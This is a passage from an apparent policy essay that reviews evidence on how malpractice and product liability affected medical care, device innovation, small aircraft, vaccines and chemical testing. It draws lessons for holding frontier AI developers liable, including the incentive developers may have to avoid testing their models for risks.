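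Courtemanche and Garuccio also acknowledge that abolishing malpractice liability would look like a success by most of the measures in this literature, because it would eliminate defensive medicine and probably attract more doctors. But injured patients would get nothing, and few people would think that the best policy.

### Are patients safer when they can sue?

Liability could produce wasteful tests and still make patients safer. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability is associated with better care, and most found no association. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of an association and five found limited evidence. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found any. Results were more evenly split in obstetrics, where seven of 16 studies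 found limited evidence of an association with outcomes such as birth injuries.

Sage and Underhill accept the review's overall answer in their editorial on it, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, but give reasons why the studies might understate the benefits of liability. The reviewers pooled changes in the law with other measures of legal risk, such as insurance premiums and numbers of claims. Doctors often don't know their own state's law or notice when it changes, so including studies of minor reforms may have pushed the overall result toward zero.

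Twenty-one of the 37 studies measured liability at least partly by how many claims doctors faced or how much the claims or insurance cost. Careless doctors attract more claims, so high liability could coincide with bad care in these studies even if liability was making doctors more careful.

Small improvements in care are also hard to detect from deaths. Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, used hospital records with an average of about 424 patients per state per year with one of several acute conditions, such as a heart attack or stroke. About 8% of them, or 34 people, died in hospital. Chance alone would typically move that number by five or six in either direction, so researchers couldn't detect the effect of a rule that saved one or two of these patients from a single state and year. They can combine many states and years, as UCLA Center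 for Health Policy Research (2022) recommends for infrequent events, but small effects on deaths remain easy to miss.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied more common harms and found that patients became less safe after states capped malpractice damages. An earlier version of their paper compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Avoidable injuries in hospitals rose by 10% to 15% in the states with caps, according to Nora Freeman Engstrom's review on Jotwell. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not rise noticeably. The researchers think hospitals and doctors made more mistakes, but usually not fatal ones. Studies that measured only deaths, or covered only the first years after a cap, could have missed the increase in injuries.

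The study relied on hospital billing records, which omit many injuries, and the researchers concede that some other change in those states might have been responsible. But the pattern was similar across states and types of injury, which makes the study hard to dismiss. Courtemanche and Garuccio also cite a study that found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after caps. Their conclusion that caps had no clear effect on quality is therefore a judgment on mixed evidence, some of which suggests that caps harmed patients.

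Engstrom finds it surprising that malpractice law would improve safety at all, because it sends doctors such a weak signal. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue. Doctors carry insurance, and an individual doctor's premiums usually don't rise after a claim. Kessler cites research in which five-sixths of the cases that led to compensation showed no evidence of negligence. If that is right, malpractice courts resemble the undiscerning courts in the earlier worked example, which gave a developer little reason to improve its safeguards.

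The figure is disputed, however. Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, cite a review in which all but one of the studies found that the malpractice system screens out most claims without merit. They think its main failing is that so few injured patients make claims, which leaves doctors and hospitals under too little pressure.

### Raising the standard instead of the damages

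Caps on damages change how much a careless doctor's victims can collect, but they don't change what counts as careless. Frakes and Jena compare a cap to a lower fine for speeding, and a change in the standard of care to a new speed limit. They studied what happened when states changed the standard of care.

Courts in many states used to compare doctors with others in the same area. If local doctors gave poor care, a doctor who did the same met the legal standard. Between 1977 and 2005, the period Frakes and Jena studied, about 16 states switched to a national standard. The change required doctors to improve where care had been worse than the national average and allowed them to do less where it had been better.

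Care improved substantially in the states that had started out behind. Deaths in hospital from the selected conditions fell by about 7%. Serious injuries to mothers during childbirth and preventable complications of delivery each fell by about a third. Hospital admissions that good outpatient care should have prevented fell by about 40%. These percentages are converted from the draft's logarithmic estimates. The effects are very large for a change in legal wording, so their exact size should be treated with some caution. The estimates for deaths and for injuries to mothers also became less certain when the researchers allowed each state to follow its own trend.

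Care did not noticeably worsen in the states where it had started out better, even though the law now held their doctors to a lower standard. Caps on damages had almost no effect on the same measures of quality. Frakes and Jena (2016) reached the same conclusions in the published version.

The contrast between caps and standards makes sense if the law mostly requires doctors to do what other doctors already do. Most doctors follow normal practice for reasons other than liability, so capping damages gives them no reason to change. But a doctor in an area with poor care has to change how she practises if courts start comparing her with doctors elsewhere.

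Frakes and Jena's results for caps conflict with Zabinski and Black's. The two teams studied different injuries and largely different periods, and the existing evidence doesn't settle which is the better guide. Both sets of results are compatible with the view that liability can improve care, but they differ on whether making lawsuits less costly is enough to undo the improvement.

Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any of the defendants who share responsibility. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted six findings that obstetric outcomes improved after states limited this rule, three of no effect and none that outcomes got worse. A possible reason is that a careless doctor could no longer rely on a richer defendant, such as a hospital, to pay her share. If so, making AI companies pay for each other's catastrophes could also make them less careful, though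 the cases differ in that a doctor and a hospital can watch each other at work.

### The anaesthesia story

Supporters of malpractice liability often cite anaesthesia as its great success. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) reports that in the 1970s and early 1980s, most malpractice claims against anaesthetists involved death or permanent brain damage, and premiums were climbing. The American Society of Anesthesiologists responded by studying old claims to find out what had gone wrong. If doctors could prevent the injuries, premiums should fall too.

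Some of the resulting precautions were simple. In 1975 a Californian insurer began requiring anaesthetists to monitor patients in two ways at once and to stay in the room unless someone equally competent took over, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums*. About a decade later, the society set detailed monitoring standards for the specialty.

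Major claims then fell sharply. One Massachusetts insurer recorded 27 major claims involving a lack of oxygen in the 18 months before the end of 1986, and none in 1988. Harvard's insurer had seen no catastrophic anaesthetic accidents during surgery in about 280,000 operations since August 1985. Ellison Pierce, the foundation's president, gives these figures in *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* (1989). In a national study from the 1970s, anaesthesia had accounted for 3.5% of malpractice claims but 11% of their cost. By 1989 anaesthesia still accounted for 3.5% of one large insurer's claims, but only 3.6% of its costs, so the typical injury had probably become less severe.

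Hyman and Silver treat this history as evidence that care improves when the risk of being sued rises. The timing supports them, and lawsuits could plausibly have made practice safer through insurers' requirements and the study of old claims. But Pierce wrote that people around the world were hotly debating the causes. He gave much of the credit to standards and monitoring devices, but acknowledged that better training and better-qualified doctors might also have contributed. A law text hosted by LSU also says that high premiums pushed the profession to set standards, but it adds that nobody could prove deaths and injuries had declined, because there were no reliable statistics apart from the claims themselves.

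Even the devices are hard to evaluate. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and warns when a patient's blood is short of oxygen. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* reports that in randomised trials it reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33% to 67% but had no statistically significant effect on deaths. Deaths around surgery are so rare that none of the trials was large enough to detect an effect on them, so the result doesn't show that the device saves nobody. Similarly, some of the studies that found no benefit from liability don't show that there is none.

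### From doctors to AI developers

The most important difference between doctors and AI developers is who pays for precautions. Kessler explains that malpractice insurance encourages doctors to take too little care by protecting them from the cost of injuries, while health insurance encourages them to take too much by paying for most of their tests. He thinks defensive medicine would hardly matter to society if patients and doctors bore the cost of the care.

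A developer pays for its own safety testing, so it is less likely than a doctor to run expensive, useless tests. It has more reason to look for cheap defences, such as the $5 million of paperwork in the earlier examples.

Refusals are an exception, because they mostly hurt users rather than the developer, much as a patient's insurer pays for a scan rather than the doctor. Competition gives developers some reason to avoid refusals, since annoyed users can switch to another chatbot. Even so, the medical evidence gives more reason to worry that liability will make developers withhold useful help than that it will make them waste money on testing.

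Doctors' financial interests and their fear of lawsuits also usually both push them to do more. A developer's financial interests push it to release models quickly, while liability pushes it to slow down. If Frakes is right that liability adds little where money already encourages the same behaviour, it should influence developers more than doctors.

The evidence for that theory is mixed. Managed care plans, which restrict the treatments insurers pay for, give doctors less financial reason to do more. Frakes found that caps on damages reduced spending by more where more patients belonged to such plans. Kessler and McClellan had found the opposite for patients with milder heart disease. The large drop in testing by military doctors, who are more often on a salary, fits Frakes's account better. But even if he is right, liability for AI developers would still have to outweigh the commercial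 pressure to release quickly.

Developers should also understand the law better than doctors do, because a frontier developer has a legal department that reads the judgments, while an individual doctor may rely on colleagues' rumours about lawsuits. Sage and Underhill think that holding hospitals liable is likely to improve care more than holding individual doctors liable, because research has traced many medical errors to how organisations work. A developer can likewise decide who checks a model before release and who can delay it.

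Developers may also respond to different parts of a lawsuit than doctors do. Insurers pay most malpractice damages, so much of what doctors fear is the suit itself. Kessler and McClellan estimated that reducing the burden of defending claims by a quarter would cut the intensity of treatment for elderly heart patients by about 6%, without harming them. A large company can hand most of that burden to its lawyers, so the damages should matter more to it than being sued, which is good for deterrence as long as the company can pay them.

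Doctors also know their patients, and most would try not to hurt them even if nobody could sue. This may be one reason care did not deteriorate in Frakes and Jena's better-performing states when the law required less of doctors. An AI company has no such tie to most victims of an attack on the power grid, so liability could do more to protect them than it does to protect patients.

But the strongest medical evidence that law improves safety comes from cases in which people already knew how to provide better care. Doctors in the worse-performing states could copy doctors elsewhere, and anaesthetists could stay in the room. The law could similarly encourage known AI precautions, such as securing model weights against theft or giving electricity companies early access to new models. Frakes and Jena's results are a reason to think the slowest companies would catch up if courts clearly expected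 these steps. Companies have no better practice to copy when nobody knows how to prevent a dangerous kind of behaviour.

The harms that liability seems to have reduced in medicine were also common. About 4% of the mothers in Frakes and Jena's data suffered serious injuries in childbirth, so hospitals saw such injuries regularly and could tell whether they were doing better. An AI developer trying to prevent the first AI-assisted attack on a power grid has no past claims to study.

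## What did product liability do to other new technologies?

Manufacturers resemble AI developers more than doctors do, because they pay for their own safety testing and one design decision affects everyone who uses the product. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits can redesign its product to be safer or stop selling it. Economists have found both responses, though most of their studies measure patents, research budgets or new products rather than injuries prevented.

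### Research rises with liability, then falls

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. Where those costs were low or moderate, companies with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. Where the costs were very high, the relationship reversed. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15%, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. The effect was stronger for research into products than for research into ways of making them, which makes sense if many lawsuits are about a product's design.

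But the study compared companies with one another instead of following them as the law changed, so the cause could run the other way. Inventive companies may attract more lawsuits because they sell more unfamiliar products. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, concedes that causality is hard to sort out. He and Moore had also found that industries with rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to their sales. Research spending also doesn't always go into safety.

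Changes in state law offer a better test. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) describe their earlier study, which found that medical device patenting fell in states that limited doctors' malpractice liability, compared with other states. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that prevent injuries, so weaker liability shrinks the market for such devices. If hospitals and electricity companies had to pay for harm done by the AI systems they use, they too might pay more for safer models, and liability could then influence even developers that nobody had sued.

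Viscusi thinks abandoning a product is often a company's best course. The drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year defending itself against four lawsuits over the Copper-7, a contraceptive device. It won, but the device brought in only $11 million a year, and Viscusi reports that Searle stopped selling it.

Courts may also treat new products more harshly than old ones. Viscusi asked a sample of state judges to choose between two drugs for use in scans on behalf of a drug company. The old drug would kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been between zero and one in 50,000. Although the new drug was safer on the best estimate, 57% of the judges chose the old one. They explained that people blame a company less for a well-known hazard than for a new one. An AI developer that expects courts to think this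 way has a reason to keep an older model with familiar faults on the market, even if its replacement is probably safer.

### A supplier with five cents at stake

In the 1980s a company called Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint in the United States. The implants began to break up inside patients, and in June 1990 Vitek went bankrupt because of the many lawsuits against it. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million. It would have had to supply material for 800 million jaw implants to bring in that much revenue from them.

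The law already favoured DuPont. Courts generally do not hold the supplier of an ordinary material liable for what a knowledgeable buyer makes from it, and DuPont had warned implant makers to rely on their own medical judgement. These protections helped DuPont win the lawsuits but did not stop patients from bringing them.

DuPont responded by refusing to sell materials to makers of any permanent implant, not just jaw implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, during the lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

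Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the scandals might have put inventors off those products anyway. Patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. Inventors applied for about one successful patent a year in each narrow category of implant, instead of the one and a half expected from the earlier pattern.

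The main cause of the decline in implant patents seems to have been the missing materials, though a loss of faith in implants among doctors and patients might also have discouraged inventors. American companies' implant patents fell even in comparison with those of foreign companies, which sold to the same doctors but had easier access to suppliers outside the United States. The suppliers' own research did not suffer noticeably. Polymer patenting did not decline significantly, even at DuPont, and Galasso and Luo (2022) reported the same contrast in the published version.

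A simple version of their economic model shows why a supplier leaves. Suppose the value implant makers place on a unit of material is spread evenly between $0 and $1, and the supplier can make it for nothing. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging 50 cents and selling to half of them. If each unit brings 50 cents of expected legal costs, the best price is 75 cents, and only a quarter of them buy. If expected legal costs reach $1, the supplier can't profit at any price implant makers would pay, so it stops selling to them. It can still sell to other industries. Those industries brought polymer suppliers about 20,000 times as much revenue as implants did, so suppliers still had a strong incentive to invent new polymers.

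Suppliers could have asked implant makers to promise to cover any legal costs, but that promise is worth nothing once the implant maker is bankrupt. Many suppliers that stayed in the market also demanded proof of insurance. Galasso and Luo think that many others left because negotiating with many small customers would have cost more than the sales were worth. The two sides would also have had to agree on how risky each implant was, and agreeing on the risk of a speculative catastrophic harm would be even harder.

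### Cloud companies and open models

A cloud company, which rents out computers, could be in DuPont's position. Suppose it earns $300,000 a year from start-ups that use AI to manage small power grids. If there is a 1% chance each year of lawsuits that would cost $40 million to defend, its expected legal costs are $400,000 a year. It would do better to drop the start-ups, even if it were certain to win every case. Large electricity companies could probably buy their own computers, but small ones might have to do without the service.

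A frontier developer that sells access to its model has a similar reason to ban high-risk, low-revenue uses. It might forbid customers to examine grid software for flaws while still selling coding help to everyone else. Unlike DuPont, it can often make its product safer and monitor how customers use it. If these measures reduce the danger cheaply, the developer has less reason to ban those uses.

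A company that publishes a model's weights may earn nothing from the people who download them, so almost any legal exposure could exceed its revenue. It also cannot stop supplying one risky group of users, because anyone can copy the weights. Its main option is to withhold the next model. But lawsuits against such a company are less likely to succeed, because it is hard to prove which model an attacker used. The implant study is therefore a weaker guide to whether liability would end open publication than to whether cloud companies would drop risky customers.

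Some of these withdrawals would be cautious rather than merely defensive. Withholding a model that can design pathogens removes a source of danger, whereas refusing to sell polymer for heart valves did nothing to fix jaw implants. Galasso and Luo estimate that the loss of devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, although they did not subtract the injuries that some of those devices might have caused.

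In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability if they did not help design or produce the implants. Implant patenting recovered gradually, starting four or five years later. Galasso and Luo treat this as rough evidence of the law's effect, since other things also changed in those years. An equivalent rule for AI might protect a cloud company that only rents out computers. It would be harder to apply to a frontier developer, because the model's own behaviour may cause the harm.

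### Waiting for the lawsuit to end

DuPont had not designed the jaw implants, so its experience does not show what happens when victims sue the company that could fix the product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), a draft of a study published in 2026, covers 45 leading medical device companies between 1995 and 2020. Sixteen of them faced mass litigation, in more than 215,000 individual cases.

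Companies that faced such lawsuits in a device category at some point had a 37% chance of applying to sell at least one new device in that category in a year without active litigation. During the litigation, which typically lasted seven years, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Competitors that had not been sued also introduced fewer new devices in the same category, but the drop was only half as large. The slowdown did not spread to other categories, even closely related ones.

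The companies' patenting held steady or increased during the lawsuits, and more of their patents concerned safety. The rate of new devices returned to its earlier level around the second year after the litigation ended, however long it had lasted. Even the longest lawsuits ended before the recovery began, though it should have started sooner if the companies had only needed time to develop safer devices.

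One explanation is that plaintiffs can use a company's redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. States differ on whether jurors may hear such evidence, and lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning anything during a lawsuit. Companies may also wait to learn what courts and regulators will require, which would help explain why competitors slowed down too.

The devices that companies introduced during and after litigation seem to have been safer. Doctors and manufacturers reported fewer problems with them, and a smaller share of the reports involved injury or death. But Galasso and Luo could not tell how many patients used each device, so some of the drop in reports may reflect lower sales. The patents are a useful check because they do not depend on usage, but a patent that mentions safety is only indirect evidence that injuries were prevented.

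If both findings are right, the same lawsuits made companies work on safer devices and also delayed their sale. Lawsuits might likewise make an AI developer hesitate over a new safeguard. But the developer can change a model on its own servers within days, and each month it leaves a known fault in place, more people may be harmed and have claims against it. An AI developer should therefore find delay less attractive than a company selling hip implants does.

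### Public reports and federal approval

The lawsuits depended partly on what the public could find out. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. It publishes most of them in a searchable database, which lawyers use to look for cases. But between 1999 and 2019, it let manufacturers of about 100 kinds of device submit many reports in summary form to a separate database that the public could not see. That database received 5.8 million reports.

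Additional public reports of device problems made litigation more likely, but additional hidden reports did not. Galasso and Luo used this difference to check their main result, because whether reports were public affected the chance of a lawsuit separately from how many problems a device had. They again found that litigation slowed the introduction of new devices.

Liability therefore works better when someone collects and publishes reports of harm. A public record of chatbot injuries could make liability work better for AI too, although it would also give companies a reason to conceal risks. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the record could contain only near misses and test results, and nobody can sue over those until someone is hurt.

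In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that patients generally cannot bring state-law claims over features of a device that the FDA has reviewed under its strictest approval process. Litigation over these devices then fell relative to litigation over other high-risk devices. The remaining lawsuits no longer slowed new products, perhaps because they concerned manufacturing faults rather than designs.

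The argument for this exemption is that expert reviewers can weigh a device's benefits to all patients, while a jury sees one injured person. That argument depends on reviewers having examined the evidence before the device goes on sale. Frontier models have no equivalent approval process in the United States, so exempting them from lawsuits would remove one check without another in its place.

### Pilots who could no longer sue

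Potential victims can sometimes prevent accidents too, and liability may give them less reason to do so. Small aircraft provide an unusually clear test of this. They stay in use for decades, and before 1994 a crash victim could sue the manufacturer over a plane built half a century earlier. Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes, and Piper went bankrupt. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alexander Tabarrok blames these lawsuits for the industry's collapse.

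In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small planes more than 18 years old. New lawsuits fell sharply, and all three companies returned to the market. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study pilots and owners. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so a sudden change in accidents at that age should come from the people who own and fly the plane.

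Accidents fell by about 11% when victims lost the right to sue, according to a draft by Helland and Tabarrok (2008). Tabarrok gives 13.6% for the published version. The draft's estimate was almost the same for planes that the law affected immediately in 1994 as for planes it affected later, when they turned 18. When the draft repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, it found no such decline. At 1993 accident rates, an 11% fall among the affected planes would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year.

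Owners retired old planes sooner, and pilots flew much less at night. They also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often. Tabarrok attributes most of the improvement to modest changes in how much and when people flew. Some of the benefit therefore came from pilots giving up trips.

It is a little surprising that pilots took more care, since a crash could kill them whether or not their families could sue. But the study does not show that manufacturers are equally careful without liability, because its design holds their decisions fixed and they could still be sued over planes built after 1994 for the first 18 years.

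Viscusi cites a broader study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who reached a similar conclusion. They found fewer accidental deaths outside road traffic between 1981 and 2000 in states that limited liability, and estimated the total reduction at 24,000. Comparing states cannot separate changes in victims' caution from changes in companies' behaviour as cleanly as the aircraft study does. Their result also conflicts with Zabinski and Black's finding that hospitals became less safe after states capped damages.

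In the power-grid example, the electricity company is in a position like the pilot's. It can patch its software and keep manual controls that work when the computers fail. If it expected the AI developer to pay for any blackout, it might spend less on both. Economists usually combine strict liability with a rule that reduces or denies compensation to careless victims, which would preserve much of the electricity company's incentive. Patients who depend on hospital equipment have no similar way to protect themselves, so compensating them is unlikely to make them careless.

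The distinction between customers and strangers also matters for the wider case against product liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that the case for product liability is weak for many products, partly because companies that sell dangerous products can lose customers even without it. This reason applies more to chatbot users, who can switch to a competitor after reading about injuries, than to victims of a blackout, most of whom aren't the AI developer's customers.

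### Vaccines and their unavoidable side effects

Vaccines cause rare and sometimes serious side effects, and by the early 1980s American families were increasingly suing the manufacturers. Regulation's *Vaccines and Product Liability* (1985) warned that the lawsuits could make existing and new vaccines unavailable. It criticised two 1984 verdicts that rested on the theory that American vaccine policy should have been different. A single manufacturer could hardly change that policy by being more careful.

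Several vaccine manufacturers left the market and shortages followed, according to Wyeth's *Brief in Response to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010). Wyeth blamed the cost and risk of litigation, but it was a vaccine company defending itself against a lawsuit at the time. The National Academies' independent 1985 report, *Vaccine Supply and Innovation*, noted that few people had tried to measure the size of the liability problem. The exits are therefore weaker evidence than the implant study, which had a comparison group.

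Congress created a no-fault compensation scheme for vaccine injuries in 1986. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011) explains that Congress wanted to stabilise the vaccine market and to help families who had found lawsuits too difficult and expensive. Families can collect without proving that the manufacturer was careless, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards. CBS News' *Vaccine court* (2026) shows that Americans still bring claims under the scheme.

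Prices fell after the law took effect. Lederle had charged as much as $11.40 a dose in 1986 for its combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It later cut the price to $5.41, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. With the $4.56 tax, a dose cost $9.97, or 13% less than before. Lederle attributed every cut to the compensation scheme and the decline in lawsuits. Its account is plausible, but the company wanted Congress to keep the scheme.

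The law weakened one incentive to make vaccines safer. In *Bruesewitz*, the Supreme Court held that families cannot sue over a side effect by arguing that the vaccine should have been designed better, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act and Preemption*. Congress had instead directed federal agencies to develop safer vaccines. This exchange was reasonable because vaccines protect unvaccinated people as well as paying customers, but it depends on the agencies carrying out that task.

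A similar tax on AI models would be hard to set. Vaccine injuries are rare, but there are enough of them to estimate how much to tax each dose. Experts who put the chance of an AI-assisted grid attack anywhere from 1% to one in a million could not agree on the amount. A flat tax would also give developers no reason to make their models safer.

### When companies redesign and when they leave

Companies were more likely to improve a product when they designed it themselves and earned enough from it to justify the legal risk. The device companies knew which injuries they needed to prevent, and most of their business was in categories that nobody was suing over. Vaccine makers were less able to escape liability by improving their products, because even a well-made vaccine sometimes injures a child. DuPont could not fix the implants, and it gave up almost nothing by leaving the market.

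A frontier developer is unlikely to abandon general-purpose models, since they are its main business. It is more likely to improve them to reduce recurring harms, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, and to withdraw features that earn little but could lead to an enormous claim. Help with grid security might be one of those features.

Viscusi and Moore's results suggest that raising damages might produce more redesign where liability is low but drive companies away where it is already very high. Their study does not identify a turning point that would apply to AI.

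Few of these studies measured how much harm liability prevented. The aircraft study counted accidents, but it tested what happened when liability ended for planes whose design could no longer change. The device study inferred safety from reports and patents. None of the studies examined a kind of harm that had never occurred. DuPont's senior lawyer told Galasso and Luo that neither his company nor the device industry had expected mass lawsuits against a raw-material supplier. DuPont sold to implant makers for decades and changed its policy only after the lawsuits began.

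## Does liability discourage developers from looking for risks?

An AI developer can test its model for dangers before release. If a test shows that the model can attack a power grid, the developer can add a safeguard. But the victims of a later attack may get hold of the result through discovery, the process in American civil cases that lets each side demand the other's relevant documents. The result would help them prove causation, because it shows that the model was capable of such an attack. It would also show that the company knew of the danger, which could persuade a jury to award punitive damages. A company can avoid creating this evidence by not running the test.

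### When it pays not to test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model could help someone carry out an attack that causes $1 billion in damage. If the model can, there is a 10% chance that such an attack will happen. A $2 million test would show whether the model has this ability, and if it does, a $10 million safeguard would halve the chance of an attack.

Society is better off if the developer tests. Without the test, the expected harm is $20 million. With it, the expected cost to society is $14 million, made up of $2 million for the test, an average of $2 million for the safeguard and $10 million of remaining harm.

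Whether testing is in the developer's own interest depends on how the test would change its chance of losing in court after an attack. The table shows the developer's expected cost in millions of dollars, with the cheaper choice in bold.

| Effect of the test in court | Chance of losing without test | Chance of losing with test | Cost without test | Cost with test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, since victims always win | 100% | 100% | 20 | **14** |
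| None, since victims win half the time | 50% | 50% | 10 | **9** |
| Results help the victims | 25% | 75% | **5** | 11.5 |
| Results help the victims and double the damages | 25% | 75% | **5** | 19 |
| Failure to test counts as careless | 75% | 50% | 15 | **9** |

When the results help the victims, the developer saves $6.5 million by not testing, and society loses $6 million. Even if the results didn't hurt the developer, and it would lose 25% of the time whether or not it tested, testing would cost it $6.5 million, which is still more than $5 million.

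Test results matter in court only if someone gets hurt after the developer has acted on them. If the safeguard stopped every attack, testing would cost the developer $4 million in every row, and it would always test. So the incentive to stay ignorant is strongest for dangers that nobody knows how to remove, such as the unpredictable behaviour that worries Weil. A developer that found such a danger would have to either hold the model back and lose the revenue or release it knowing that a jury might call it reckless, and it can avoid that choice by not running the test.

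Punitive damages add little to the threat of liability if compensation alone would bankrupt the company, but the same test results could also be used in a lawsuit over a smaller attack.

### Chemicals that nobody tested

This argument is older than modern AI. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, reported that more than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research, and she partly blamed the courts. A worker who develops cancer decades after handling a chemical must present research showing that the chemical can cause the disease. Few victims can pay for that research, and a government study of a single chemical took six to eight years. If the manufacturer doesn't do the research, probably nobody will, and the worker's claim fails, which Wagner calls "immunity for ignorance".

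Some gaps in knowledge are nobody's fault. For example, showing with 95% confidence that a chemical gives cancer to fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents. Other gaps exist only because nobody has paid for basic tests. Wagner objects that courts make victims bear the consequences of both. She thinks manufacturers should do the basic tests, because they know what is in their products, which may be a trade secret, and can change a product before they sell it.

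Testing does not reliably protect manufacturers from liability. Only some states accept the state-of-the-art defence, and plaintiffs can often sue in one that doesn't. A company whose testing falls slightly short of the standard loses the defence, and plaintiffs can use any unfavourable test results against it.

Shavell argued that strict liability would lead companies to gather the right amount of information about risk. In the table's first row, where victims always win, the developer's costs are the same as society's, and the developer runs the test. Wagner replied that this result assumes victims can prove their case without the company's research, which they can't do for many chemicals.

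Margaret Berger, whom Ramakrishnan cites, also explained in 1997 why a corporation might rationally decide not to test or disclose. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner 2024) describes how corporations have also delayed or reduced their liability by controlling the science that victims need, particularly in biomedicine.

The 80% figure fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Toxicity tests are expensive, and Wagner also blames weak market incentives and government programmes that failed to require the research. Many of those chemicals might have gone untested even if nobody could sue.

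### Are AI models like chemicals?

Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI. A few companies have the leading experts and the most advanced systems, and some of the worst dangers, such as models that evade human control or help people make biological weapons, are still poorly understood. Society therefore relies on the developers to discover these dangers. He considers better information about the risks perhaps the most urgent need in governing frontier AI, and he finds it disturbing that tort law can discourage companies from producing it.

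He adds that regulators give makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods a reason to test, whereas AI developers have no comparable regulator, which slightly overstates the difference. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that California's S.B. 53, a September 2025 law, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. But the law caps penalties at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people, which is small compared with the possible damages in a lawsuit.

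Regulation doesn't guarantee that companies will look for risks either. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research that found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts. Serious problems persisted despite the industry's formal safety procedures. Companies and officials evidently have reasons other than lawsuits to avoid learning about risks.

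Wagner limits her argument to harms that appear long after exposure and that only the manufacturer is likely to study. The cause is usually easier to prove when a product injures someone immediately. It may also be easier to prove in many chatbot injuries, because the victim's family may have the conversations. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid does its damage immediately, but its victims may be as unsure of the cause as the worker with cancer.

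Outsiders can also test a released model much faster than a chemical. A researcher with an account can start trying to get dangerous help from a chatbot the day it is released. A developer that avoids testing a public model therefore can't count on its problems staying undiscovered, and may prefer to find them before a critic does. Outsiders can't test a model that the developer uses only internally, so Ramakrishnan's concern is most serious there.

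### A release that leaves no logs

Developers can also affect what evidence exists after an attack. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If the developer publishes them, victims won't have the usage logs that could show that the attacker used the model. Victims could more easily show that the model could have helped the attacker, because their own experts could test it, but they need to prove both.

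Suppose a model on the developer's servers has a 1% chance of enabling a $1 billion attack, and victims could use the logs to prove its role 80% of the time. If the developer publishes the weights, the chance of an attack doubles to 2%, but victims could prove the model's role only 20% of the time. Publication raises the expected harm from $10 million to $20 million, but under strict liability it cuts the damages the developer can expect to pay from $8 million to $4 million.

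Under negligence, victims must also prove carelessness. If juries found publication careless in 90% of cases and keeping the model on the company's own servers careless in 30%, the developer's expected damages would be $3.6 million for publication and $2.4 million for using its own servers, so the safer release would be cheaper. But if juries found publication careless in only half of cases, its expected damages would fall to $2 million, and the riskier release would again be cheaper.

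Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that replacing negligence with strict liability wouldn't remove the incentive to remain ignorant. Under strict liability, victims need to prove little besides causation, so evidence of causation becomes more damaging to a company. Victims would also keep looking for evidence of what the company knew, because it could bring them punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering. He accepts that negligence has a similar problem and that any liability for harm will discourage some investigation.

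His preference for negligence depends on juries recognising when publication was unreasonable, which is hard when experts disagree about how dangerous the model is. The example also leaves out most of what a developer would consider, such as the money it could earn by selling access. Logs can even protect a developer by showing that the attacker used its model for something harmless. A developer that kept the model on its servers but stored fewer logs would gain some of the legal advantage of publication, and would be less able to notice an attack being prepared.

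### When lawyers direct the investigation

Researchers have studied a similar choice at companies that have been hacked, which must decide how much to find out and write down. American law generally keeps a client's communications with a lawyer confidential, including those with experts the lawyer hires to help give legal advice. It also protects material that lawyers and their experts prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Hacked companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and direct the technical investigators, hoping to keep the investigators' findings out of court.

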